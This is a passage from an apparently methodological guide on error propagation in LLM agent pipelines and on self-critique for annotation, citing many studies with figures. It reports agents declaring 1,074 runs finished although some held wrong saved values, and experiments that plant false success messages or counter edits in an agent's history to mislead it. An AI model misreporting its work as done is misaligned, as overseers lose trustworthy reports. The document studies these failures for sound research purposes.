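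*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows why there may be no single per-step accuracy p. In a 400-step bookkeeping task, the small model Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, had to count records, process each one and recognise any it had seen before. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Errors in recognising repeats rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half of the task to 0.011 in the second, partly because the later repeats were further apart. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each step, counting failed in all 20 runs, but any effect on processing the current record was too small to detect.

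Serval also added 10 to the counter once, in the model's own earlier answer. The count was still off by 10 about 16 to 20 steps later in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the exact true count came before every message, the model returned to it in all 20 runs, usually at the next step.

The rates from an 8-billion-parameter model do not apply to the much stronger models that researchers now use, and neither does the size of the self-conditioning effect in models that answer without thinking. Stronger models still depend on what the context contains, however. If the Supervisor's summary dates Verel's port job to 2009 and the conflicting press release is no longer in the context, a more capable coder has no better chance of recovering the 2010 date unless it searches again.

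For more recent models, the most informative test is *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026). Its main experiments used gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5. Both took over half-finished planning tasks in which another model had saved a wrong value in a grid, for instance the wrong venue in a weekly plan. There were 319 such starting points. The researchers edited the history that the new model received and counted how many of the next two or three open or wrongly filled slots ended up correct:

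| Change to the history | Slots correct | Comparison | Slots correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A note names the mistake and gives the correct value | 66% | A note of equal length with no content | 51% |
| The earlier step now shows the correct value as saved, while the grid still holds the wrong one | 44% | Original history, mistake included | 50% |

Both edited histories showed the correct value, but it helped in one and did harm in the other. A likely reason is that the rewritten step made the slot look finished. The exact cause is uncertain because the two edits differ in other ways, such as where the value appears and who seems to have supplied it, and because many runs hit a limit of 24 steps.

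In a second experiment, on simulated phone apps, Pakhomov and colleagues changed only one confirmation message in the history. When the app's database had not been updated, a message reporting success instead of failure lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the database had been updated, the success message raised the share from 38% to 49%. By the researchers' stricter test, six of eight models from four companies showed this pattern.

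This mechanism differs from self-conditioning because the models relied on a false report about the state of the work rather than imitating bad answers. The finding therefore gives no reason to doubt that thinking cures self-conditioning, but it shows that recent models can still be misled by what earlier steps wrote down. False reports also arise without tampering. Agents declared 1,074 of 1,350 source runs finished, and 393 of these held a wrong value that the software had confirmed as saved. A data pipeline that condenses its notes after every round runs the same risk, because a summary usually lists a finding as settled and leaves out the doubts.

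### How much later steps repair

If later steps can undo mistakes, accuracy need not fall towards zero. Let a_t be the share of runs that are in a correct state after step t. At each step, a correct state turns wrong with probability e, and a wrong state turns right with probability r, so

a_{t+1} = (1 − e)·a_t + r·(1 − a_t).

If every run starts out correct, the solution is

a_t = r/(r + e) + [e/(r + e)]·(1 − e − r)^t.

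The second term shrinks with every step, and accuracy settles at r/(r + e). With an error chance of 5%, the results are:

| Steps | No repair | 5% repair chance per step | 20% repair chance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

The long-run level depends only on the ratio of r to e. A model that makes a fifth as many mistakes, each a fifth as likely to be noticed, reaches the same 0.80 more slowly.

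Other researchers use nearly the same model for LLMs that revise their own answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) defines the chance that a model keeps a right answer (1 − e here) and the chance that it corrects a wrong one (r). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats both as constant from round to round and derives an upper limit on accuracy from them. In a data pipeline, repair can come from a critic, a second source or a software error message, and r is much less likely to stay constant across such different events.

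*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the best count of how often agents recover from their own errors. It covers 1,259 runs of agents that edited documents, used spreadsheets and browsed websites. Two LLMs proposed where errors had occurred, and three researchers checked every proposal. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help. The share was 55% on desktop tasks, ranging from 46% to 66% among three models, and 33% on web tasks with GPT-5.

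These are shares of errors that agents eventually repaired, not values of r, but they cast doubt on a constant r. If agents had a 20% chance of repairing an error at each step, they would fix almost 90% of errors within ten steps. Duan and colleagues found that recovery often came within a few steps, but nearly half of the errors were never repaired. Some of those probably occurred too late in the run, but the pattern suggests that some errors are easy to notice and others are close to permanent. In one of their examples, an agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field on an airline's site, and recognised the problem one step later because the screen showed it.

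However, agents do not always fix visible errors. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), faulty hardware caused agents to send malformed tool calls. They still completed the task after 3.3% to 25.9% of these calls, depending on the model. Some recovered by detecting that their intended change had not happened and trying again. Others compared the call with the tool's specification and found the mismatch.

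A search that brings up the wrong Tomas Verel gives neither clue. The call is valid, the page loads, and it describes a plausible career. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls such cases "history error accumulation", in which later steps reuse an early mistake as if it were correct, and the output is consistent but wrong. Checking the final record for contradictions would not catch this kind of error.

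Recovery looks rarer when whole runs are counted instead of individual errors. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, the agent never recovered to solve the task in 69.5% of the runs with at least one mistake, and its written reasoning never mentioned the error in 38.5%. The 69.5% figure is compatible with Duan and colleagues' figure, because an agent can repair two errors and fail on the third.

When an error occurs also matters. In the structured test environments of *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early mistake, while agents that compared whole sequences of future steps consistently recovered. A web research agent can hardly make that comparison, because a page's contents are unknown until the agent opens it.

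An intermediate score can also improve when accuracy does not. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), each model in a chain revised the text produced by earlier models. Over three models, an automated score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. A researcher who tracked only the first score would have concluded that the chain was removing errors.

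### What a low final score does not explain

An agent's poor results do not by themselves show that errors compounded across its steps. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared three ways of turning a plain-English question about program code into a query for the analysis tool Joern. In the first, the model wrote the query itself. In the second, it filled in a form with fixed fields, and ordinary software built the query. In the third, an agent chose among five tools in a loop of up to ten steps. With Qwen 2.5 72B and 60 trials per design, the model scored 43.3% when writing the query directly, 58.3% with the form and 25.0% as an agent. The form-based design solved every task that the agent solved.

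Narasimhan observes that the agent averaged 4.8 steps and that 90% accuracy per step would give about 59% end to end, which he considers consistent with the gap. He adds that the experiment did not isolate compounding. That caveat deserves more weight than the calculation, because 59% is more than double the agent's actual score of 25%. Per-step accuracy would have to be about 75% to produce that score, and nobody measured it. Some per-step accuracy would fit any final score, so a low score cannot confirm the compounding formula.

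The failures suggest several causes. In eight of the 60 trials, the agent used up its ten steps without giving an answer. In others, a tool returned the correct result but the agent garbled it in its final reply. The scoring was also stricter for the agent, because it compared the agent's written answer with the tool's raw output; with a looser match, the agent scored 35.0%. The form could also express every question in the test, which will not be true for a researcher collecting biographies from scattered sources. The study is good evidence for using a fixed form where one is possible, at least with the older open-weight models it tested.

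*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) sorts 397 failures from the research literature and 1,196 from software projects on GitHub into 65 types, and records the stage at which each failure arose. MAST, an earlier taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, has 14 types, and 63% of the GitHub failures belong to types with no counterpart in MAST.

The main causes of failure differ greatly between the two collections. In 47.5% of the GitHub cases, the main cause lay outside the agent. Failures of an external tool or programming interface accounted for 26.3% of the GitHub cases and 2.8% of those in the literature, while planning failures accounted for 0.7% and 8.1%. Li and colleagues warn that these shares reflect what people report and can observe. A wrong start date in a dataset, unlike a crash, usually doesn't lead to a bug report, so the GitHub figures probably understate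 the errors that matter most for data collection.

External failures fit the compounding formula particularly badly. If a search service is down for an hour, every unit processed in that hour may lose evidence, however accurate the model is. The taxonomy also shows that failures are hard to attribute to a stage. A failed tool call may come from a wrong argument, a broken service or both. When two human coders independently classified 150 of the GitHub failures, their agreement (kappa) was 0.71 on whether the agent was responsible and 0.69 on the stage.

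### Injecting errors on purpose

Researchers who insert an error themselves know where it started and can follow it from there. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in six multi-agent workflows built from three Qwen models. The agents answered questions that require facts from several documents. The same false information went to every agent that read the shared input in some runs, and to only one agent in others.

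Averaged over the six workflows, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the shared input, and by about 2 to 4 points when it reached only one agent. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points in each workflow when all agents got the false information. The loss also depended on how the agents were connected. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 0.38 to 0.08 in a mesh of agents, but only from 0.34 to 0.28 in a workflow with rounds of feedback.

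If a shared archive contains a page about the wrong person, every later call reads that page, so adding more coders or a vote would give little protection. These measures would help more when only one of several coders makes a mistake.

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict the damage from measurements on single agents, with a method they call REPA. They ran each question with and without the inserted error, and a separate LLM rated from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output had changed, for four kinds of error. From these ratings they estimated two matrices per agent. A describes how changes upstream enter the agent's input, and M describes how a change in the input shows up in the output. For an error z that enters a chain of two agents at the start, the predicted change at the end is

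ŷ = M₂A₂M₁A₁z.

If an error can take several routes through the workflow, the method adds up the contributions of all of them.

The predictions ranked the conditions well. The rank correlation between predicted and measured damage was 0.83 to 0.85 for the three models, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a regression that left out the intermediate steps. They estimated the size of the damage much less accurately, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, barely better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. Across ten subject areas, the average error ranged from 0.02 for questions on DNA to 0.49. The method predicts how much the content changes, not whether the final answer is right. The LLM that rated the changes could also see notes on what had been inserted, although it was told to ignore them.

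None of the six workflows used tools, and the two newer Qwen models ran with thinking off, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to how much a search agent on a current frontier model would lose. The gap between shared and local errors is more likely to persist, because it arises from how many agents receive the false information.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses a design closer to data collection. It intercepts an agent's first tool call and replaces one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent can notice the mistake only from the result the tool returns. A researcher collecting biographical data could run a similar test by replacing the first page the agent retrieves with one about another person of the same name. The share of runs that still end in the right value would estimate c₀ for this kind of error.

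### Stage scores and the third condition

A coder tested on hand-picked pages receives different input from one that works with the pages the search finds. Separate scores for each stage may therefore not meet the third condition, that the scored procedure also labels the remaining units, even though the search model, coding prompt and settings are the same as in the full run.

If a search finds the right page for 90% of units, and a coder is right on 90% of them in a test where a person supplies the right page, the full pipeline could be right on anywhere from 80% to 100% of units. It would be right on 80% if the two stages fail on different units and a wrong page always leads to a wrong value, and on 100% if they fail on the same units and every wrong page happens to lead to the right value. Accuracy can also fall below 80% if the coder receives the right page in a different form than in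 the test, such as a long summary that is full of irrelevant text or states a guess as fact.

REPA starts from local measurements. It measures how each agent responds to wrong input, which accuracy on clean input does not show, and it also uses information about how the agents are connected. Even with this information, it is better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Stage scores are still useful for finding the weakest part of a pipeline, but they cannot replace a score for the final values of complete runs.

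For the same reason, a researcher who replaces one stage needs a new end-to-end score, even if the new version does better on its own test. A better search model, for example, may return longer pages that the coder handles badly. A new score is also needed after changes to seemingly minor settings, such as how many past turns stay in the context, how the system condenses its notes, and the maximum number of steps. If a pilot covers prominent ministers whose careers take five steps to establish, but the full dataset consists mostly of deputy ministers whose careers take thirty, the pilot's score comes from runs with far fewer chances to go wrong.

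## Self-critique as a second opinion on a label

Many researchers try to repair more of a pipeline's mistakes by adding a critic to review the labels. Self-critique is review of this kind inside the pipeline, by the model that produced the label or by another LLM. It comes in four forms, which differ in what the critic has that the coder lacked:

| Form | What the second call adds | Example for a protest label |
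|---|---|---|
| Same model, no new information | The first answer and an instruction to check it | "Review your label and correct any mistakes" |
| Same model, rules from human error analysis | A description of mistakes that people found in earlier labels | "Reject the label if the text only announces a future march" |
| Different model | Different training, and so perhaps different mistakes | A second company's model reviews the label |
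| Critic with outside evidence | Search results, program output or another document | The critic looks up whether the march took place |

Researchers call self-critique that uses no new information "intrinsic self-correction". Most research on self-critique is about this form, and it often uses maths and logic problems rather than labels.

### Detecting, locating and correcting

A critic may have to notice that something is wrong, find where it went wrong and supply the right value. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested these abilities separately in three older models, using 500 school maths problems. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its wrong solutions but corrected only 27% of them. Claude 3 Haiku detected 10% of its wrong solutions and corrected 29%. A model can correct a mistake it has not detected because a request to check the work often makes it solve the problem again.

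Li also asked the models to name the faulty step and then gave each model its own answer as a hint. The hint lowered GPT-3.5's correction rate from 27% to 15% and Claude's from 29% to 13%. Li concludes that hints hurt every model, but the third model, from DeepSeek, corrected eight of its 30 errors with a hint and five without.

Li tested detection only on wrong solutions. A critic that rejected everything would get a perfect score on that test, so the 82% may partly reflect a tendency to reject solutions whether or not they are wrong. A researcher also needs to know how often a critic rejects correct labels.

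Detecting an error in a yes-or-no label is enough to correct it, but a critic that correctly rejects a start year or one of twenty categories can still replace it with another wrong value. Locating the error matters most in pipelines with several stages. For example, a critic that receives only the coder's label and the retrieved page may be unable to detect that the page describes someone else with the same name.

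### A critic with rules from human error analysis

Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, tested a critic on a real annotation project. They were studying how senior members of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source software projects, judge a project at the end of its probation. They had 3,149 emails about these decisions and six codes for the reasons people gave, such as the quality of a project's mentors or its fit with Apache's culture. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o received one email and one code definition per call and returned a yes or no with a short rationale.

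On a test set of 120 emails that two experts had labelled, F1 ranged from 0.74 to 1.00. The perfect score was based on about six positive emails. When the model labelled the full collection, it assigned several codes more often than expected from the test results. One of the researchers therefore audited 60 randomly chosen positives for each code. The share of false positives ranged from 8% for Corporate Involvement to 53% for Mentor Engagement (54% in the paper's abstract).

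The mistakes were all of two kinds. In a misinterpretation, the model ignored part of the definition. For example, it might assign Mentor Engagement because the writer mentioned being a mentor, although the definition requires a comment on the mentoring itself. In meta-discussion, the email debated whether something should count as a criterion without applying it to the project.

The critic was a second call to the same GPT-4o version. It received the definition, the email and the coder's rationale, and its prompt described the two kinds of mistake. It reviewed only positive labels, which made up 15% of the total. The researchers therefore avoided 85% of the calls a full review would have needed, but the critic could not find positive cases the coder had missed.

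The critic's main instruction was what Dunivin and colleagues call the sufficiency rule, under which the critic may reject a label only if none of the coder's reasons holds up. For example, if an email mentions a mentor's title in one line and praises the mentor's guidance in another, the praise is enough to keep the label. The critic also had to accept a plain assertion about the project without demanding evidence for it. For two codes, the researchers added warnings, for instance that the length of a mentorship does not show its quality.

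An earlier prompt used a rigid decision tree, which seemed to distract the model from the sufficiency rule. The final prompt repeated the rule for emphasis, but the critic still sometimes rejected a valid label because one of several reasons given for it was bad.

They used the critic on the four codes with the most false positives. The counts below follow from the rates they report:

| Code | False positives among 60 audited | False positives the critic rejected | Valid labels the critic rejected | F1 before and after |
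|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor Engagement | 32 | 27 | 7 of 28 | 0.55, 0.79 |
| Technical and Market | 28 | 21 | 2 of 32 | 0.52, 0.69 |
| Cultural Alignment | 16 | 12 | 3 of 44 | 0.83, 0.88 |
| Policy Compliance | 12 | 7 | 0 of 48 | 0.83, 0.87 |

The reported gains, which the researchers calculated before rounding, range from 0.04 to 0.25. To estimate F1 for the whole collection, they labelled 150 new, randomly chosen emails. Some codes were so rare that this sample contained only a handful of positives, so they combined it with the audit. If r is the share of emails that the system labels positive, v the share of those positives that are valid, and π the share of all emails that meet the definition, then

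true positives = r·v, false positives = r·(1 − v), missed cases = π − r·v.

The random sample provides r and π, and the audited positives make the estimate of v more stable. This design is sensible for rare codes, but it makes the result depend heavily on the audit. For Mentor Engagement, the number of positives among the 150 emails fell only from seven to five.

The same audit supplied the error types for the critic's prompt, so the critic was partly tuned on the cases used to score it. The auditor read the model's rationale while judging each email, which may have biased some judgments towards the model's. After the audit, the researchers tightened the definitions so that meta-discussion no longer counted. The drop from the first test scores to the audit results therefore reflects both the model's errors and a stricter standard. The F1 values before and after adding the critic use the same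 standard, so comparing them is fairer.

GPT-4o is now an old model. A current one would probably misread fewer definitions and follow the sufficiency rule more reliably, leaving a critic less to fix. The size of these gains is specific to GPT-4o and these codes, but auditing the full-scale output and writing the recurring mistakes into a critic's prompt can work with any model.

### How good a critic has to be

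Suppose a collection contains 100 real cases of a code. The coder finds 95 of them and adds 95 false positives. A critic then reviews all 190 positives:

| | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 95 | 95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.655 |
| Critic removes 70% of the false and 10% of the true | 85.5 | 28.5 | 0.75 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Critic removes 20% of the false and 10% of the true | 85.5 | 76 | 0.53 | 0.855 | 0.654 |

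The last row represents a critic that shares most of the coder's misreadings. F1 stays the same and precision rises slightly, but recall falls from 0.95 to 0.855, so the dataset loses almost a tenth of the real cases. If most of the lost cases come from one country or one kind of email, the critic has also introduced differential error.

Let P be the number of real cases, F the number of false positives before the review, d the share of false positives that the critic removes and w the share of true positives that it removes. F1 rises only if

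d / w > 1 + P / F.

In the example, the right-hand side is about 2.05, so a critic that wrongly removes 10% of the true positives must remove more than 20.5% of the false positives to raise F1. With 10 false positives instead of 95, the right-hand side would be 11, and the same critic could not raise F1 even by removing every false positive. This supports Dunivin and colleagues' decision not to use a critic on the two codes with few false positives. Their critic for Mentor Engagement rejected a quarter of the valid labels in the audit, and it helped only because so many of the coder's positives were false.

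A similar condition applies to a critic that can change labels in either direction. If a share a of the labels is correct at first, and the critic corrects a share r of the wrong ones and wrongly changes a share e of the correct ones, accuracy rises only if r·(1 − a) > e·a. At 90% initial accuracy, a critic that corrects 30% of the wrong labels must wrongly change less than about 3.3% of the correct ones, and this limit falls as initial accuracy rises.

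### A second look without new information

In 2023, Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, improved results on several tasks. Huang and colleagues then found that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. Some of the earlier successes had depended on telling the model when its answer was wrong. These results come from models that researchers no longer use, and newer evidence is mixed.

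Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked models to review their own answers on several kinds of task. They counted how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, as a percentage of all answers:

| Task | Model | Accuracy before and after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas (SAT) | DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6%, 92.7% | 14.5% | 0.4% |
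| Multiple-choice reasoning (BBEH) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0%, 34.5% | 12.75% | 13.25% |
| Expert questions (HLE) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2%, 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

In the logic task, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. These are hard to find but easy to check, and no model turned more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong during review. On the expert questions, the review changed about a fifth of Gemini's answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, for a net gain of 1.2 points. In a dataset, that many changed labels could alter a comparison between groups even though accuracy barely changed.

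Across BBEH subtasks, the gain from self-correction was larger where two LLM judges rated the answers easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65). Stav and colleagues conclude that self-correction works best when the model can check its answer against explicit requirements.

The results in *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Anyone can check a solution in seconds, but after one round of Self-Refine, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 85% to 52%, because 38% of its answers went from right to wrong. Its average over five tasks fell from 69% to 61%, while GPT-4o's rose from 34% to 36%.

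The prompt seems to matter as much as the task. Wan and colleagues propose having the model restate the problem and its constraints before it answers again, which raised DeepSeek-R1's average to 72%. They were comparing rival methods with their own, and some of the rivals' failures look like technical faults rather than bad judgment. One rival method, which uses a checklist, lowered o3-mini's score on the Game of 24 from 87% to 0%. Still, a badly designed review can harm a pipeline even when answers are easy to check.

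*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a benchmark by Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), is more favourable. Self-Refine raised average accuracy across several models from 19% to 41% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The starting figure is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so part of the gain may come from repairing unusable answers. The benchmark gives clearer support for using outside evidence. Reflexion, which is designed to work with external tools, raised accuracy on the question-answering test HotpotQA by 7.2 points with its tools and lowered it by 11.2 points without them. Adding correction methods brought little benefit to models already trained to reason at length.

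*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested self-critique on labelling itself, using 200 items from each of five expert-labelled datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. Self-Refine lowered GPT-4o's average accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 68.7% to 68.4%. One task was to judge whether a sentence leans towards looser or tighter monetary policy, and a model has no independent way to check that judgement. A review without new information has its best chance on explicit codebook exclusions, such as a rule that voting procedures do not count as policy compliance, because these are closer to the logic task.

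How the prompt attributes the answer may also matter. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) describes work by Tsui on a "self-correction blind spot", in which models tend to correct other people's mistakes more readily than their own. Dunivin and colleagues presented the label to GPT-4o as another AI's work, which may have helped, but they did not test the effect of this wording.

### Mistakes that models share

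In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labelled six datasets, mostly of images, and six models acted as critics, estimating the probability that each label was wrong. People would then review the most doubtful labels. The best critic was usually a model other than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o came close on most of the datasets when it judged its own labels. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped the critics more consistently than it helped the models that assigned the labels.

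Using a different model for the second opinion may help only a little, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures.

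Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this pattern, because good models would then agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. Oversights by human coders cause the same problem in annotation projects. But some wrong options also mislead many models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models had an accuracy of 0.843, compared with 0.905 for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model was right.

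*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Forecasting is only loosely comparable to labelling, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Shared errors also distort a critic's estimate of accuracy. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges of others, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted mistakes they also made. They underrated more accurate models because they sometimes rejected correct answers. The share of labels a critic accepts is therefore not an estimate of the share that is correct.

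### Deliberation between models

Human coders often discuss a disputed text until they agree, and several research teams have built LLM versions of this procedure. Tseng and colleagues had three models label each item separately. If the labels differed, every model received the others' labels and reasons and chose again, for up to two rounds. Discussion was more accurate than a vote on the initial labels, and agreement between the models became almost perfect.

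Accuracy improved much less than agreement. In one legal dataset, models working alone had chosen the right label less than half the time, yet their discussion still ended in near-complete agreement. The group often settled on a wrong label although one model had started with the right one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer, whether right or wrong. The other two models changed theirs more often, but not reliably for the better.

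Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, found no general benefit from discussion between agents. They used six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to assign eight codes to 579 passages from maths tutoring sessions. Two copies of the same model, each with a persona such as "bold" or "empathetic", discussed each passage, and a third copy decided if they could not agree. Of 432 comparisons between the group and a single copy, 70 showed a significant difference, and 65 of these favoured the single copy. The other five all involved the same model and code.

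The results may differ because Tseng and colleagues combined different models, while Borchers and colleagues gave different personas to copies of one model. The copies had the same training, so they probably made many of the same misreadings. They also argued little, giving reasons only about 80 times in 900 turns from the most successful configurations.

The measure of success was also weak. Borchers and colleagues counted the percentage of yes-or-no decisions that matched the human label, which ranged from 82% to 90% for the groups. Because most of the codes were rare, a system that never assigned any code would have matched about 92% of the decisions, based on the human coders' frequencies. The comparison gives no reason to use discussion, but it is also a poor test of whether discussion helps to find rare cases.

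### Agreement is not validation

High agreement between a coder and a critic can mean that both are right or that both make the same mistakes. Suppose each labels 100 texts with a yes or no, and each is wrong on ten:

| | Texts on which they agree | Correct labels among these |
|---|---|---|
| They share one error | 82 | 81 (98.8%) |
| They share eight errors | 96 | 88 (91.7%) |

The pair with more agreement has the less accurate agreed labels. Without reference labels, a researcher would see only the agreement figures, 82 and 96, and would probably trust the wrong pair.

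Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, found a similar gap in practice. Two coders, both running the small model gpt-4o-mini, applied 20 codes to texts from education, law, sociology and medicine. Their agreement (kappa) was above 0.85 for every code, but F1 against the human labels ranged from 0.31 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.68. Agreement this high between two copies of one model mostly shows that they read the codebook in the same way, whereas between human coders it would usually be a sign of a clear codebook and careful work.

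Disagreement is more useful than agreement, because at least one of two conflicting labels must be wrong. In Kim and Mitchell's data, average accuracy was only 0.60 on texts where the coders disagreed or one of them answered "undecidable".

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement to decide what experts should look at. Six models labelled 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions with an early codebook. For each utterance, the researchers calculated

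D = −Σ p_c·log₂ p_c / log₂ n,

where p_c is the share of models that chose label c and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all six agree, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if they choose six different labels. Experts labelled some of the most disputed utterances and explained their choices, and an LLM used the explanations to revise the codebook. With the revised version, the models matched the experts' consensus on 64.9% of a separate test set, compared with 57.8% for a codebook that the experts had refined over six months. Two automatic methods that revised the instructions without any expert labels did worse than the early codebook.

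Sending only disputed texts to experts makes good use of their limited time, but they never see the mistakes on which all the models agree. Similarly, when a critic refers only the labels it flags as doubtful, people never see the mistakes it misses. To estimate accuracy, the researcher also has to check a random sample of the labels that were not sent for review.

Adding or changing a critic calls for a new end-to-end score, as does any other change to a stage, because the critic's effect depends on which errors it receives. Suppose a researcher replaces the coder in the worked example with one that still finds 95 of the 100 real cases but adds only 10 false positives, giving an F1 of 0.927. The same critic, still removing 70% of the false positives and 10% of the true positives, improved the old coder's labels but now lowers F1 to 0.907, a drop that only a score for the final labels would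 reveal.

The new score needs reference labels that were not used to write the critic's rules, from coders who have not seen the critic's verdicts or rationales. The sample must also include units that the first coder labelled negative. Dunivin and colleagues suggest checking a small sample of negatives. If it contains many missed cases, they suggest running the critic on negatives too, with the rule reversed so that one valid reason is enough to change a "no" to a "yes".

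## Tools and web search: when the system gathers its own evidence

A critic that can search the web has evidence that the coder lacked, as does any pipeline that finds its own sources. This breaks the second condition for trusting a validation score, that the model and the human coder judge the same text. If a human coder reads Tomas Verel's ministry CV while the agent reads a newspaper profile, they may record different careers even if neither misreads anything.

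### Where a wrong value can come from

When a researcher supplies the text, a wrong label usually means that the model misread the text or misapplied the codebook. A system that gathers its own evidence can go wrong in three more ways:

| Error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed source | The agent never opens a page that contains the fact | No search brings up the report that covers 2012 to 2014 |
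| Wrong source | The agent relies on a page that is false, outdated or about someone else | It uses the profile of a shipping executive with the same name |
| Bad summary | The agent reads the fact but loses or changes it in its notes | It drops the conflicting start date of 2010 |
| Bad reading | The notes contain the fact, but the coder gets it wrong | It enters an advisory seat as a full-time job |

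A test on supplied texts can miss most of a pipeline's errors. Suppose the officials in a sample held 100 posts between them. The agent opens pages that mention 85 of these. For five it relies on a page with wrong details, its summaries leave out another eight, and the coder misreads four of the remaining 72. The final data contain 68 correct posts, a recall of 68%. A test that gave the coder the finished summaries would cover only the last step, where the coder gets 68 of 72 posts right, or 94%. Even a perfect coder would raise recall only to 72%.

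*CroissantMiner* (2026) contains a clear example of a condensation error, or bad summary. The system fills in standard descriptions of machine-learning datasets from their documentation. For the HellaSwag dataset, the correct entry lists web scraping, software collection and manual curation. A single-pass version gave all three. A version that first located a relevant passage and then extracted the answer from it gave only web scraping, because that passage named the source websites but none of the other steps.

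A wrong source can do more damage because it may corrupt a whole record. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) tested an agent that compiles dossiers on scholars, starting from profile pages such as a university homepage. If the agent picks a namesake's profile, the publications and grants it then collects belong to the wrong person.

Researchers can set reference labels for such a system in two ways. Coders can read only the pages that the agent saved, which tests whether the agent read them correctly, or they can start from the official's name and search independently, which tests the final value. Coders who search independently may also miss pages, so a mismatch does not prove that the agent was wrong.

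### An annotator that looks things up

The smallest change to single-pass annotation is to keep the supplied text but let the model look things up about it. Findeis and colleagues built an annotator of this kind, which picks the better of two chatbot answers. Its fact-checker splits each answer into single claims and rewrites them to make sense on their own, so "it has eight storeys" becomes "the Leaning Tower of Pisa has eight storeys". It then searches the web for each one, and an LLM judges whether the results support the claim. The code tool runs the proposed program in a code interpreter and can write extra tests for it. The maths checker uses the same interpreter with a different prompt. A final model call receives the question, both answers and all the tool results, and picks the better answer.

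To test the fact-checker, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 questions. They then put one to three false names, dates or numbers into one answer of each pair, so they knew which answer was better without relying on a human judgment. They made similar comparisons for maths and programming, always pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one:

| Task | Annotator | Correct without tools | Correct with tools |
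|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual texts | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual texts | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 88% | 93% |

The detailed prompt, called ArenaHard, also tells the model to write its own answer before judging. On the factual texts, this prompt alone raised accuracy by 15 points, and adding the tools raised it by only two more. A researcher who had compared the tools only with the simple prompt would have credited them with an 18-point gain, most of which came from the detailed prompt.

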